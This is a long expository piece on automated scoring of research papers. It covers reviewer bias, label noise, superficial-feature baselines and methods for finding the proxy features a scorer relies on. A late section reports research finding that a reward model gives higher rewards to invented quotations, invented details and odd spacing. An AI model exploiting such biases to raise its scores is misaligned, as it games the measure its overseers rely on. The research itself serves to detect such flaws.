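In *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020) changed the English of four research abstracts to test whether style sways reviewers. They had each abstract translated into Chinese and back, then edited it so that the science stayed the same and the English was understandable but clearly non-standard. Scholars rated the abstracts' scientific quality on a five-point scale, with no information about who wrote them.

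The non-standard versions of the abstracts received lower ratings (a coefficient of −1.34, p = 0.048), but the evidence is weak, and Politzer-Ahles and colleagues call the results statistically inconclusive. Only 37 people rated all four abstracts, and another 16 rated some. Because of an error in the survey, half of the participants saw only standard English, so just two abstracts appeared in both versions. When the analysis included only complete responses, the effect was smaller and no longer significant (−0.94, p = 0.18). Nobody checked whether readers understood both versions equally well.

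Saposnik, Ovbiagele and colleagues (2014) studied submissions to the medical journal *Stroke* in *Effect of English proficiency and research funding on acceptance of submitted articles*. Causes are harder to isolate in real publishing because researchers can't randomly assign English proficiency or funding to authors. A difference in acceptance rates could therefore reflect resources or the research itself as well as reviewers' reactions to the writing.

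*The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* reports that, among surveyed researchers who had published one paper in English, 36–38% of non-native speakers said a journal had rejected their work because of the English, compared with 14% of native speakers. These reasons for rejection are self-reported. In *Academic publishing and the myth of linguistic injustice*, Hyland disputes that such a bias exists and argues that the idea demoralises authors who use English as an additional language. Bias against non-standard English is plausible, but its size is unknown.

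The evidence on author identity is stronger. In an experiment at a 2017 web search conference, described in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) assigned each paper four reviewers, two of whom could see the authors' names. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by about 1.6 for papers from famous authors and from top universities, and by about 2.1 for those from top companies. Because both kinds of reviewer read the same papers, better work from famous authors cannot explain the difference. Henry, in *Study*, describes a similar result at an orthopaedic journal, where reviewers were more likely to recommend a mock submission when they could see its distinguished authors' names.

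The benefit of hiding names is less certain. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment by Pleskac, Kyung, Chapman and Urminsky with 530 conference submissions, found that reviewers who saw names favoured papers with more senior co-authors. But blinded and unblinded review shared only 40% of their top-rated submissions, and the researchers attribute part of that difference to noise. According to Information Matters' *Does Double Blind Peer Review Reduce Bias* (2022), hiding names reduced prestige bias less than its researchers had hoped and made reviewers disagree more. Reviewers may agree more when they see a famous name because it gives them a common reason to be generous. If so, hiding names could make labels less reliable but more valid.

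### Checking a set of labels

A developer can begin by having two groups score the same random sample of papers, including weak ones that authors might have withdrawn. Each group should be as large as the one that produces an ordinary label, and neither should see the other's scores. Agreement within one group after discussion is a poor substitute, because reviewers adjust to each other. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees barely changed from the initial scores (0.575) to the final ones (0.586). For numerical scores, the developer should report the correlation between groups, and for decisions, the share of papers accepted by one group that the other rejected. The sample needs to be large, since the 2014 NeurIPS correlation had a standard error of 0.065 with 166 papers.

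Next, the developer compares labels on matched work. An editor prepares two versions of each paper that differ in one property, such as the standard of English, and a specialist confirms that the content is the same and equally clear. The developer then assigns the versions at random to different reviewers. To test the effect of author identity, the developer can use the same paper with and without names.

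Suppose the case B reviewers (0.8Q + 0.2S) receive two versions of each paper that differ in polish by two standard deviations, so the true difference in their ratings is 0.4. With the error variance of 0.60 from the table, detecting this difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 59 papers, each rated in both versions. If the versions differ in polish by one standard deviation, it takes about 236. A much smaller test may well miss a real bias.

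Finally, the developer should keep a written record with the labels that gives, for each suspected bias, the measured effect and its margin of error, or states that nobody has tested for it. In the 59-paper test, the margin would be about ±0.28, so a result of zero would not rule out a moderate bias. This kind of test cannot detect some biases. If every available expert undervalues an unfamiliar research topic, no editor can change the topic and keep the paper the same, and a second group of experts will repeat the error. The record should list such biases and state that no model fitted to these labels can be shown to avoid them, however well it predicts the labels.

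## How well superficial features alone predict the score

A features-only baseline is a simple model that predicts the label from superficial features such as length, readability, layout and word counts. It cannot check a proof or judge whether an experiment answers its question. A developer trains it on the same labels as the full scorer, tests both on the same papers, and compares the baseline's accuracy with that of guessing, that of the full scorer, and the highest accuracy possible given the randomness in the labels.

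If a venue rejects 64% of papers, a program that always answers "reject" is right 64% of the time, so accuracy alone can overstate how much a model has learned. One remedy is to report the share of that program's errors that the model removes. In *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (2018), Kang and colleagues predicted acceptance from the words of a paper and 22 coarse features, such as the length of the title and whether the abstract contained "deep" or "neural". Their best model made up to 22% fewer errors than always guessing the more common outcome. At a venue that rejects 64% of papers, a 22% reduction would lower the error rate from 36% to 28%. Another remedy is to test the model on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, where guessing scores 50%.

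### Words, readability and subject

Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière (2021), in *Textual analysis of artificial intelligence manuscripts reveals features associated with peer review outcome*, used only the words in the titles, abstracts and introductions of 12,364 manuscripts from the PeerRead collection to predict peer review outcomes. Their logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, had an F1-score of 0.58 to 0.68, against about 0.5 for random guessing. The F1-score combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. Introductions predicted the outcome best and titles worst.

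The most predictive words described the paper's subject. "Neural", "gradient" and "train" were associated with acceptance, while "logic", "rule" and "knowledge" were associated with rejection. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière consider this compatible with a bias towards fashionable methods. However, only the 427 ICLR papers had actual acceptance or rejection decisions. For the preprints that made up most of the collection, "rejected" meant that the paper had not appeared at any of the conferences considered, so a "rejected" paper on fuzzy logic may have gone to a different venue.

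Accepted manuscripts were also harder to read by two standard formulas, and they contained more jargon. The pattern was the same for manuscripts from inside and outside the United States. The effects were small. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière also point out that harder papers might be better, which they could not check because the only available measure of quality was the review process they were studying.

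### A small network on three conferences

Checco and colleagues collected 3,341 papers: 1,018 submissions to WCNC 2018, a wireless communications conference, plus 909 from ICLR 2018 and 1,414 from ICLR 2019. For each WCNC paper, the program recorded which of the 20,000 most common words appeared. For ICLR, it used the frequencies of 2,000 words, giving more weight to words that appear in fewer papers. It also used 25 general measures, including readability formulas, text length, number of pages, file size and the ratio of text to images.

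These features went into a neural network with two layers, of 32 and 16 units, and a single output. Despite having few units, the WCNC version had 640,577 parameters, more than 600 for each paper in the collection. It could easily have memorised its training papers, so only its results on new papers count.

The network correctly predicted the decision for 74.0% of new WCNC papers, with an F1-score of 72.3%. Random guessing scores about 50% on both measures, because WCNC accepted nearly half of these papers. If the researchers held out a fifth of the papers for testing, the accuracy has a margin of error of about ±6 points.

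For ICLR papers, however, a preliminary analysis by Checco and colleagues found no useful rule linking a paper's content to the final decision, so they predicted the average reviewer score instead. The network's error was 0.79 points on a ten-point scale, which they call the median error in the article's text and the mean absolute error in its table. Three-quarters of the predictions were within 1.2 points.

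The network's average error was 0.79 points out of 10, compared with 0.96 for giving every paper the median score from the training set. As Checco and colleagues acknowledge, reviewers rarely use the ends of the scale, so any guess near the middle is usually close. The average squared error is more informative here, and the network reduced it by about 36%, from the median's 1.40 to 0.90. That is a real gain, but still far from near-perfect prediction.

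Superficial features could still be related to ICLR decisions despite failing to predict them. ICLR accepted about 36% of these papers, so a model had to be right more than 64% of the time to do better than rejecting every paper. With that baseline and only 2,323 papers to learn from, a model could easily miss a weak association.

Checco and colleagues' two explanations could both be partly true. Poor presentation may accompany poor work, and it may also sway reviewers. In an interview with Editage, *Why is there resistance to considering AI for manuscript evaluation?*, Checco said that in the second case the network would be learning "lazy" behaviour from reviewers who look for easily recognised faults under deadline pressure. Checco added that nobody could yet say how much each explanation contributes.

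Both explanations assume that the network detected good presentation. Checco and colleagues write that papers with high readability scores were more likely to get a favourable recommendation, but Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière found the opposite. Most of the network's inputs were individual words, and some of the strongest for ICLR, such as "imagenet" and "github", indicate the subject or type of work rather than the quality of its presentation. A features-only baseline can predict well without measuring presentation, so a developer should fit one baseline to subject words and another to style features.

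### Sixty simple counts and a trained scorer

Konan and colleagues provide a baseline and a full scorer for the same kind of data. They fitted logistic regressions to about sixty features that a short program can count, such as the number of words, references to figures, mathematical symbols and words associated with particular subjects. One regression used ICLR decisions, and the other used arXiv preprints, again treating a paper as rejected if it was absent from the proceedings. In both collections, half the papers were accepted and half rejected.

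| Model | Accuracy on ICLR papers | Accuracy on arXiv papers |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Simple features | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Best general language model tested | 65.6% | 68.5% |
| PaperScorer, extracted text | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| PaperScorer, page images | 68.3% | 77.5% |

The ICLR test set contained 1,670 papers, so the 68.3% has a margin of error of about ±2 points. The lead over the simple features is larger than that, but the two figures may not be strictly comparable, because Konan and colleagues tested PaperScorer on recent papers and describe the simple models only as "full-data" fits. The choice of years matters, since the image model was right on 70.9% of ICLR papers from 2025 and 66.5% of those from 2026.

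The sixty counts were more accurate than some much larger systems. GPT-5.5, working as an agent that could open the text and page images, was 55.3% accurate on ICLR papers. It rejected 90% of them, so most of its errors came from an acceptance threshold that was too high. Its ratings put a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 67% of the time. Accuracy below the baseline therefore doesn't prove that a system ranks papers less well.

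Much of PaperScorer's advantage disappeared when the source of the papers changed. The image model trained on the full arXiv collection classified 60.7% of ICLR papers correctly, slightly fewer than the simple model. The comparison favours the simple model because it was fitted to ICLR's own decisions, but changing the image model's threshold did not close the gap, because it also ranked the papers less accurately. Whatever the image model had learned beyond the simple features was partly specific to its training source.

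The regression weights show which counts affected the predicted score most. Konan and colleagues standardised the features, so each weight gives the change in predicted score when that feature increases by one standard deviation.

| Feature | Weight for ICLR | Weight for arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Paper length (logarithm of word count) | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Sentences in the abstract | +0.23 | −0.01 |
| Vocabulary richness | +0.21 | 0.00 |
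| References to figures, per page | +0.18 | +0.10 |
| References to appendices, per page | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| Mention of an ablation | +0.09 | +0.14 |
| Mathematical notation | +0.06 | +0.19 |
| Share of citations from 2024 or later | +0.09 | −0.15 |
| Words in the abstract | −0.14 | +0.04 |
| Average sentence length | −0.18 | −0.24 |

Length has by far the largest weight in both collections. In a logistic regression, a weight of 0.47 multiplies the odds of acceptance by e^0.47, or 1.6. A paper with an even chance of acceptance would have a 62% chance if it were one standard deviation longer and its other features stayed the same. Revision may account for part of length's weight, since the ICLR files date from after the discussion with reviewers. In every year after 2020, revised papers were allowed one or two more pages than submissions.

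The other weights are less stable. Three of the ten change sign between the two collections, and vocabulary richness has no weight on arXiv. The share of recent citations may partly indicate a paper's posting date, because Konan and colleagues balanced the ICLR collection by year but not the arXiv one. Weights on related features also depend on each other. The number of words in an abstract is the number of sentences multiplied by their average length, and the regression includes all three, so the weights are poor evidence that ICLR reviewers like abstracts with many sentences and few words.

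Confident wording had little effect on the predicted score. Words such as "clearly", "significantly" and "superior" had weights of +0.03 for ICLR and +0.02 for arXiv, while hedges such as "might" and "perhaps" had weights of 0.00 and −0.02. Overstated results can't be distinguished from strong ones by counting these words, so the weights are weak evidence about how reviewers respond to overclaiming. They suggest that a scorer would gain little from counting such words.

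Most of the sixty weights lie between −0.05 and +0.10, so Konan and colleagues conclude that simple features do not cleanly separate accepted papers from rejected ones. That is true, but many small weights can add up to a useful prediction, and the accuracy of 61.1% measures their combined effect.

### The ceiling set by label noise

Konan and colleagues used the disagreement between the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 to estimate the best accuracy any model could reach. They assumed that each paper had an unknown probability p of being accepted by a randomly chosen committee, and made three calculations.

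First, the average of p is the acceptance rate, which they took to be 0.26. Second, two independent committees disagree about a paper with probability 2p(1 − p). They set the average of this to the observed disagreement rate, 0.23, so the average of p² is 0.26 − 0.23/2 = 0.145. Third, they assumed that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The two averages determine the curve, which gives most papers a small chance of acceptance and relatively few a large one.

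Given p for every paper, an ideal predictor would predict acceptance when p is above 0.5 and be right 83.3% of the time. In a balanced test set, accepted papers are more common than at the real conference, so the best cut-off falls to 0.26 and the ideal predictor's accuracy to 80.2%. Relative to that maximum, the simple features achieve 37% of the possible improvement over guessing on ICLR papers, and the image model achieves 61%.

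Konan and colleagues call 80.2% a soft reference point, since it rests on one experiment and an assumed curve. It is probably somewhat high, because the acceptance and disagreement rates they combined do not match. If the 118 papers withdrawn after review count as rejected by both committees, the committees accepted 22.7% of papers and disagreed on 23.0%, which gives a ceiling of about 79%. Without those papers, they accepted 26.2% and disagreed on 26.6%, which gives a ceiling of about 76%. The second ceiling is the better match for the ICLR test, which also leaves out withdrawn papers. Against that ceiling, the image model would have covered 69% of the distance.

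The revised files that PaperScorer reads may contain clues about what a particular committee asked for, and a model that used them could in principle exceed the ceiling. The estimate also does not apply to the arXiv collection, where some of the "rejected" papers may never have been rejected by any committee. PaperScorer's accuracy was near 90% on preprints in the format of AAAI, a general AI conference. That is implausibly high if the decisions were as noisy as those at NeurIPS. Some of those papers may have been easy to classify for reasons unrelated to reviewers' judgments.

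Accuracy also varies with how highly reviewers rated a paper. Konan and colleagues grouped ICLR papers by average reviewer rating and found that the image model was accurate for the lowest and highest rated papers but close to chance in the middle. The general language models were accurate only for the lowest rated papers. An overall accuracy of 68% therefore combines good predictions for clear cases with predictions little better than guesses for middling ones, where editors most need help. The model may lack relevant information about the middling papers, or their outcomes may depend mostly on which reviewers they got. At NeurIPS, area chairs said many of the disputed papers could have gone either way, which supports the second explanation without ruling out the first.

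### Judging a paper by its appearance

A list of counts leaves out most of a paper's overall visual impression, which researchers call its gestalt. In *Deep Paper Gestalt* (2018), Jia-Bin Huang trained an image network to separate good papers from bad ones by appearance alone. The network rejected half of the bad papers and only 0.4% of the good ones. When Huang tested it on *Deep Paper Gestalt* itself, the network predicted rejection with a probability of over 97%.

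These figures are weak evidence about peer review. The good papers came from the main computer vision conferences, and the bad ones came from workshops, which are smaller meetings held alongside them. Konan and colleagues note that workshop papers are shorter and have different headers, so a network can tell them apart without detecting any difference in polish. *Deep Paper Gestalt* warns that the network may reject papers with good material but a bad layout, and suggests ICLR's public records as a source of real acceptances and rejections.

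PaperScorer uses those records, with anonymous files for both outcomes. Its image version was 2.3 points more accurate than its text version on ICLR papers, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 4.2 points. The images include figures, table layout and page arrangement, which text extraction discards. A graph can contain a paper's main result, so the 2.3 points do not measure the effect of appearance alone.

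Konan and colleagues then made the text hard to read by tiling ten pages into a single image of 2,380 by 1,512 pixels, and trained a new model on such images. To estimate how much text survived, they asked the untrained version of the model to transcribe the pages. It recovered about 80% of the text from separate page images but only about 30% from the tiled ones. Yet the new model's accuracy was 66.1%, compared with 68.3% before the pages were tiled, and about the same as the accuracy of the model that read the full text.

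This is the best available evidence that appearance predicts decisions at ICLR, but it does not show that appearance is enough. The readable 30% may well include the title, headings and other large type, which reveal the paper's subject and structure. The transcription test also measures only what the untrained model can write out, and the trained model may detect words that it could not transcribe. Konan and colleagues say that they cannot separate the effect of appearance from that of the readable text. A cleaner experiment would replace every letter with a random one of similar width while keeping the figures and layout, then restore the original text and set every paper in one plain format.

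### Whether the scorer repeats the baseline

On ICLR papers, the simple features beat guessing by 11.1 points and the image model beats it by 18.3. The two models may be right about different papers, or about the same papers for different reasons, so the ratio of these gains doesn't show that 61% of the image model's skill is superficial.

If both accuracies refer to the same papers, they are consistent with the image model being right about anywhere from 48% to 100% of the papers that the simple model gets right.

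The running example shows how misleading the ratio can be. Suppose reviewers judge quality alone, as in case A, and accept the better half of the papers. Suppose also that all the variables are normally distributed. A features-only baseline uses only polish (S). One scorer uses only M, the noisy measure of quality, and another uses both M and S, with the weights found earlier.

| Model | All papers | Papers that polish classifies correctly | Papers that polish classifies wrongly |
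|---|---|---|---|
| Polish alone | 67% | 100% | 0% |
| M alone | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| M and polish | 77% | 88% | 56% |

The baseline gains 17 points over guessing and the scorer with both features gains 27, a ratio of 61%, the same as for PaperScorer. But the scorer that doesn't use polish gains 25 points, which gives an even higher ratio of 67%. The ratio doesn't measure how much a scorer relies on polish, because polish and M carry much of the same information about quality.

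The baseline's accuracy is a lower bound on what superficial features can predict, so the remaining 7.2 points do not necessarily reflect understanding of the research. Konan and colleagues' features do not measure how well a figure is drawn or how neatly a page is arranged, and their baseline is a logistic regression, which cannot learn that a feature matters only in combination with another. A richer baseline might close part of the gap with features that are just as superficial.

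Two further tests use only the existing papers. The first fits a new regression that predicts the label from the scorer's output and the simple features. If adding the features doesn't improve the prediction, the scorer's output already contains whatever information in them helps predict the label. In the running example, adding polish raises the accuracy of the M-only scorer from 75% to 77% but doesn't change the accuracy of the scorer that already uses polish.

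Konan and colleagues attached a list of simple statistics to each paper and retrained their models. The image model's accuracy fell by 0.4 points on 2025 papers and 1.5 on 2026 papers, while the text model's rose by 0.6 and 0.7. They suggest that the text model already picks up these signals from the text. That is plausible, but a model may also fail to make good use of numbers added to a long document. A regression on the scorer's finished output would avoid this problem.

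The second test compares the scorer's accuracy on papers that the baseline classifies correctly with its accuracy on papers that the baseline gets wrong. In the table, the gap is 32 points for the scorer that uses polish and 7 points for the one that does not. Some gap remains even without polish because papers whose polish matches their quality tend to be further from the borderline, which makes them easier to classify. A developer therefore needs to look for a gap larger than this effect would produce, but the size of the effect is hard to calculate for real papers.

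It also helps to test the scorer on accepted and rejected papers that do not differ in a suspected feature. Accepted and rejected papers in the AAAI format were equally long, yet PaperScorer was more accurate on them than on papers from any other large venue. Length alone cannot explain that result, although it is the strongest of the simple features. A developer could build a similar test by pairing each accepted paper with a rejected one of similar length, subject and year, then measuring how often the scorer ranks the accepted one higher. If that figure falls to 50%, the test gives no evidence that the scorer can predict acceptance from anything beyond the matched features.

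A result well above 50% would show that the scorer uses something other than length, but the scorer could still reward length. In the running example, both scorers rank papers with identical polish by M, so they produce the same order. To find out whether a scorer rewards polish, someone has to change a paper's polish while keeping its content fixed.

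## Which features a trained scorer relies on

Editing papers to test a scorer is slow, so a developer first needs a shortlist of features to test. Anyone can look up the weights e-rater gives its features. A neural network's weights aren't labeled by feature, and the company behind a commercial language model may not release them at all. The methods below need only the scorer's inputs and outputs, and each is better at identifying features the scorer might rely on than at proving that it does.

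### Comparing the scorer with the experts

The simplest method is to measure a feature in many papers and check whether it correlates more strongly with the scorer's scores than with experts' scores. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, did this with 99,277 journal articles from the Research Excellence Framework (REF) 2021, the UK's assessment of its universities' research. They were suspicious because language models' scores seem to agree better with experts' scores when the models see only the title and abstract than when they see the full text, which would be odd if the models were judging the research.

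Three versions of ChatGPT scored each article from its title and abstract, using the REF's instructions and its scale of one to four stars, and Kousha and Thelwall averaged the scores. They then measured each abstract's length, words per sentence and syllables per word, and calculated its Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which combines the last two measures into the American school grade needed to understand the text. The table shows the number of statistically significant rank correlations across the REF's 34 subject fields.

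| Feature of the abstract | ChatGPT's scores | Experts' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grade level | 23 positive, 1 negative | 9 positive, 6 negative |
| Length in words | 22 positive, 7 negative | 3 positive, 12 negative |

In chemistry, for example, grade level correlated with ChatGPT's scores at 0.21 and with the experts' at 0.08. The correlation with length was less consistent across fields. ChatGPT gave higher scores to longer abstracts in history (0.22) and philosophy (0.21) but to shorter ones in clinical medicine (−0.31), where journals often prescribe an abstract's structure and limit its length.

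The comparison uses a weak measure of expert judgment. REF assessors scored every article, but the individual scores no longer exist. Only the number of each department's submissions that received each star rating is public, so Kousha and Thelwall gave every article its department's average. This hides any difference between articles from the same department. If a tenth of the variation in scores lay between departments, the average would correlate with an article's own score at only √0.1, or 0.32, and a true correlation of 0.35 between expert score and grade level would appear as 0.11.

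To check this, they used individual scores for 500 articles in each of six health and life science fields. The table gives the correlations with grade level.

| Field | ChatGPT, 500 articles | Individual scores, 500 articles | ChatGPT, all articles | Department averages, all articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Public health | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
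| Allied health professions | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Psychology | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Biological sciences | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Agriculture | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The gap appears with both measures, and Kousha and Thelwall conclude that department averages are an adequate substitute. But the individual scores are Thelwall's own estimates, not the REF assessors'. With 500 articles, each correlation also has a margin of error of about ±0.09.

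A feature can correlate more strongly with the scorer's output than with the label even if the scorer does not overrate it. In case A of the running example, polish correlates with quality at 0.50 and with the scorer's output at 0.66, although the scorer gives polish exactly the weight that best predicts quality. This happens because the label contains variation that the scorer cannot predict, which lowers the label's correlation with every feature. For any feature in a least-squares scorer, the correlation with the output equals the correlation with the label divided by R, the correlation between output and label. For polish, that is 0.50/0.76 = 0.66. The correlation for M, the noisy measure of quality, rises in the same way, from 0.71 with the label to 0.94 with the output.

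If ChatGPT's scores for clinical medicine correlated with Thelwall's at 0.4, a well-calibrated scorer would show correlations 2.5 times as large as his. The observed ratio is about 2.7, so on that assumption the figures are little evidence of a bias towards complex language.

Differences in sign are harder to dismiss, because random error shrinks a correlation without reversing it. In philosophy, department averages fell as grade level rose (−0.11), while ChatGPT's scores rose with syllables per word (0.21). But this could be because departments do different kinds of philosophy. Kousha and Thelwall also compared ChatGPT's scores with citations, which are available for each article. In several medical and scientific fields, grade level had a positive correlation with ChatGPT's scores but a weak, usually negative one with citations. Averaging cannot explain that result, although citations measure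 something different from expert opinion.

Kousha and Thelwall acknowledge that none of these correlations is causal. Dense abstracts may accompany something else that raises ChatGPT's scores, such as complex statistics, which were associated with higher ChatGPT scores in an earlier study of tourism research. Suppose, in case A, that a paper's file size correlates with polish at 0.8 and is related to quality only through polish. File size will then correlate with quality at 0.40 and with the score at 0.53, although the scorer is not given it as input.

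A developer who has labels for individual papers can run a sharper test on the scorer's errors (label minus score). On the training data, least squares leaves no correlation between the errors and any feature it uses. If papers with more figures have mostly negative errors on new data, the scorer gives those papers more credit than their labels justify. The test detects only this excess, so in case A it would not flag polish, because the labels justify its weight of 0.29.

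### Explaining a single score

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different approach and set out to explain one prediction at a time. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), starts by listing the words in a text. A program makes perhaps several thousand copies of the text, deleting a random selection of words from each, and runs the model on every copy. It gives each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finally, it selects a small number of words and finds the weighted sum of their presence or absence, g(z), that comes closest to the model's scores f(z), by minimising

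Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))²

The weights in g are the explanation. A word with a large positive weight raised the score of this particular text.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A classifier trained without the headers relied on the names of frequent posters instead, and held-out accuracy did not reveal either shortcut.

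Checco and colleagues also applied LIME to their network, this time varying general measures as well as words. According to LIME, one accepted ICLR paper had a higher predicted score because it had few sentences, used many difficult words and never mentioned "quadratic". Its low page count, short text and low average number of syllables per word reduced the score. Another paper's score was lower because the word "decoding" was absent, which they attribute to the large number of papers on decoding at the conference. They class this as overfitting, along with the first names that raised scores in an early version of the model. LIME is most useful in cases like these, because an editor can see without statistics that a missing word or a first name is a bad reason for a score.

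The other items are harder to interpret. In the first explanation, having few sentences raises the paper's score and being short lowers it, yet sentence count and text length almost always rise together. Correlated features make explanations unstable. For example, two scorers might use standardised word and page counts that correlate at 0.95. One computes 0.4 × words, and the other computes 0.6 × words − 0.2 × pages. Their scores correlate at 0.99, so their accuracy on ordinary papers would be nearly the same. But varying the two counts separately would correctly show that extra pages have no effect in the first scorer and lower the score in the second. Papers that gain pages without gaining words are rare in any training set, so retraining the network could easily change how it treats them, and therefore change the explanation.

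Shapley values, another common way to explain a score, come from the theory of how to divide a group's winnings among its members. The method adds features one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages each feature's contribution over every possible order. The contributions always add up to the difference between the paper's score and the average score. However, the program has to substitute a value for each feature it hasn't yet added, and when features are correlated, the choice of value affects the contributions.

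A scorer that computes 0.5M and ignores polish (S) gives a score of 0.5 to a paper with M = 1 and S = 1. If the program fills in missing features with values from random papers, M receives all the credit. If it uses values typical of papers that share the known features, M receives 0.375 and polish 0.125, because polished papers tend to have a higher M. The second method therefore credits a quarter of the score to a feature the scorer never uses. The first method is better for a developer who wants to know what the scorer responds to, even though it creates unrealistic papers.

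An explanation of one paper's score may also not apply to another paper. LIME fits a linear model near one input, and Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter there without mattering overall, or the reverse. Checco and colleagues ran LIME on a varied set of papers and found that greater length could raise the predicted score when certain keywords were present and lower it in other contexts. The words "hyperparameters" and "quadratic" also counted in favor of some papers and against others. A single explanation therefore doesn't justify telling authors to write longer papers. An average over many papers could show no effect for a feature that strongly affects each paper's score.

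LIME's weights also depend partly on which random copies it uses. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that this randomness introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook. Running LIME again with new random copies takes little effort and shows which weights are too unstable to report.

Finally, LIME can only explain a score in terms of the parts its user chooses to vary. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia colour covers the whole picture, so hiding patches will not reveal the rule. A paper's confident tone or tidy layout is similarly spread over every page, and deleting words mostly tests how the scorer reacts to broken sentences.

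### Searching for features nobody has listed

A language model can suggest features that a developer would not have thought to measure. In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for the unstated criteria behind peer review scores. They started with 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, paired papers from the same conference whose scores differed by more than one standard deviation, and sampled 5,000 pairs.

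Bao and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini summaries of 50 pairs of papers and had it propose five reasons why one paper in each pair had scored lower. They then used a model to judge, for every pair and every reason, whether the higher-rated paper was better in that respect. Pairs that no reason explained went into the next round, where o3-mini proposed five new reasons. After four rounds, the twenty reasons covered 97% of the pairs. For comparison, they also asked the model 250 times, without showing it any papers, what makes papers score differently, and used GPT-4o to count how often human reviewers' comments touched on each reason.

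| Fault of the lower-rated paper | Named without seeing papers | Pairs explained | Mentioned in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not theoretically rigorous | 92% | 18% | 57% |
| Too little testing of robustness | 84% | 28% | 53% |
| Unclear place in the literature | 30% | 65% | 50% |
| Needs dense background knowledge | 2% | 59% | 7% |
| Little contact with neighbouring fields | 6% | 77% | 1% |

Bao and colleagues conclude that reviewers talk about rigour but also reward storytelling and context. Across the twenty reasons, how often reviewers mentioned a reason correlated at 0.49 with how often that reason appeared unprompted in the model's output, and at −0.14 with the share of pairs the reason explained. With only twenty reasons, the second correlation is indistinguishable from zero, though three other language models gave similar results.

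The 97% coverage is less impressive than it sounds, because five unrelated reasons that each fitted half the pairs by chance would also cover 97%. The low figure for rigour is ambiguous. The model had to answer "no" whenever two papers were equally rigorous, and it worked from summaries written by GPT-4o, in which gaps in a proof are hard to find. It was also less confident in its judgments of the earlier, more conventional reasons. The shift from rigour to storytelling may therefore partly reflect what a language model can detect in a summary. The list is still a valuable source of ideas, since few developers would have thought of measuring contact with neighbouring fields.

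The study explains human scores, but a developer can apply the same procedure to a scorer by forming pairs from its outputs. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) ran a search of this kind on Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that led a standard benchmark at the time, and added a test of each suggestion. One language model looked at answers and their rewards and suggested attributes that high-scoring answers shared. Other models rewrote answers with and without each attribute. The search kept attributes that raised the reward but that a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disliked, then generated variations on them and repeated the process. Of 17 final candidates, 10 passed on fresh prompts.

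One of the ten was putting three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it by accident, after a sampled answer contained a typing error. The reward model penalised spelling errors and repeated words, but extra spaces raised the reward. The search had also turned up invented quotations from officials, so Wang and colleagues tested invented details in general, in answers about events that never happened. These details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, while the judge preferred the answers containing them only 16% of the time. The preference for invented quotations was therefore a special case of a broader preference for invented details.

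Some preferences appeared for only one kind of question. Formatting an answer as a list raised the reward by 2.3 points for how-to questions but made no difference across a broad mixture of questions. A developer looking for proxies in a paper scorer should likewise search separately for theoretical and experimental papers.

Most of a language model's suggestions about what a scorer relies on are wrong, or at least untestable. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, asked GPT-4o why three reward models preferred one answer to another. They then added the feature GPT-4o named to the losing answer, which should raise its reward, and removed it from the winning answer, which should lower its reward. Only 35–38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests. If each edit had moved the reward up or down at random, 25% would have passed. Smaller language models trained on the results of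 such tests reached 38–48%.

He et al. used one of their trained models to look for suspicious patterns in 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model. They identified six likely shortcuts, including padding, polished wording, an assertive tone and precise statements of uncertainty. Other researchers found that different reward models penalize hedging, so "I'm not sure" and "80–90% confidence" are better treated as separate features. Whether giving a confidence figure is a shortcut depends on whether the writer had grounds for it, which this kind of search cannot determine.

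### From suspects to a test

The search for possible proxy features should come first because it takes little effort and wrongly suspecting a feature does no harm at this stage. A developer can give a language model pairs of papers that the scorer rates very differently, matched by subject and year, and ask it to list possible reasons for the difference. The developer can then do the same with pairs that the human labels separate. Reasons that appear only in the first list deserve attention. LIME explanations for a few dozen dissimilar papers will add particular words and names to the list of possible proxies.

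Each suspected feature then needs a definition precise enough for a program to count. Such definitions are hard to write. In preliminary experiments for *UNMASK* (2026), a system that looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, GPT-4o-mini produced vague descriptions and often wrote faulty logical expressions for them. For example, "storytelling" is too vague, but "cites at least three papers from outside the field" is precise enough, even though it captures only part of the idea.

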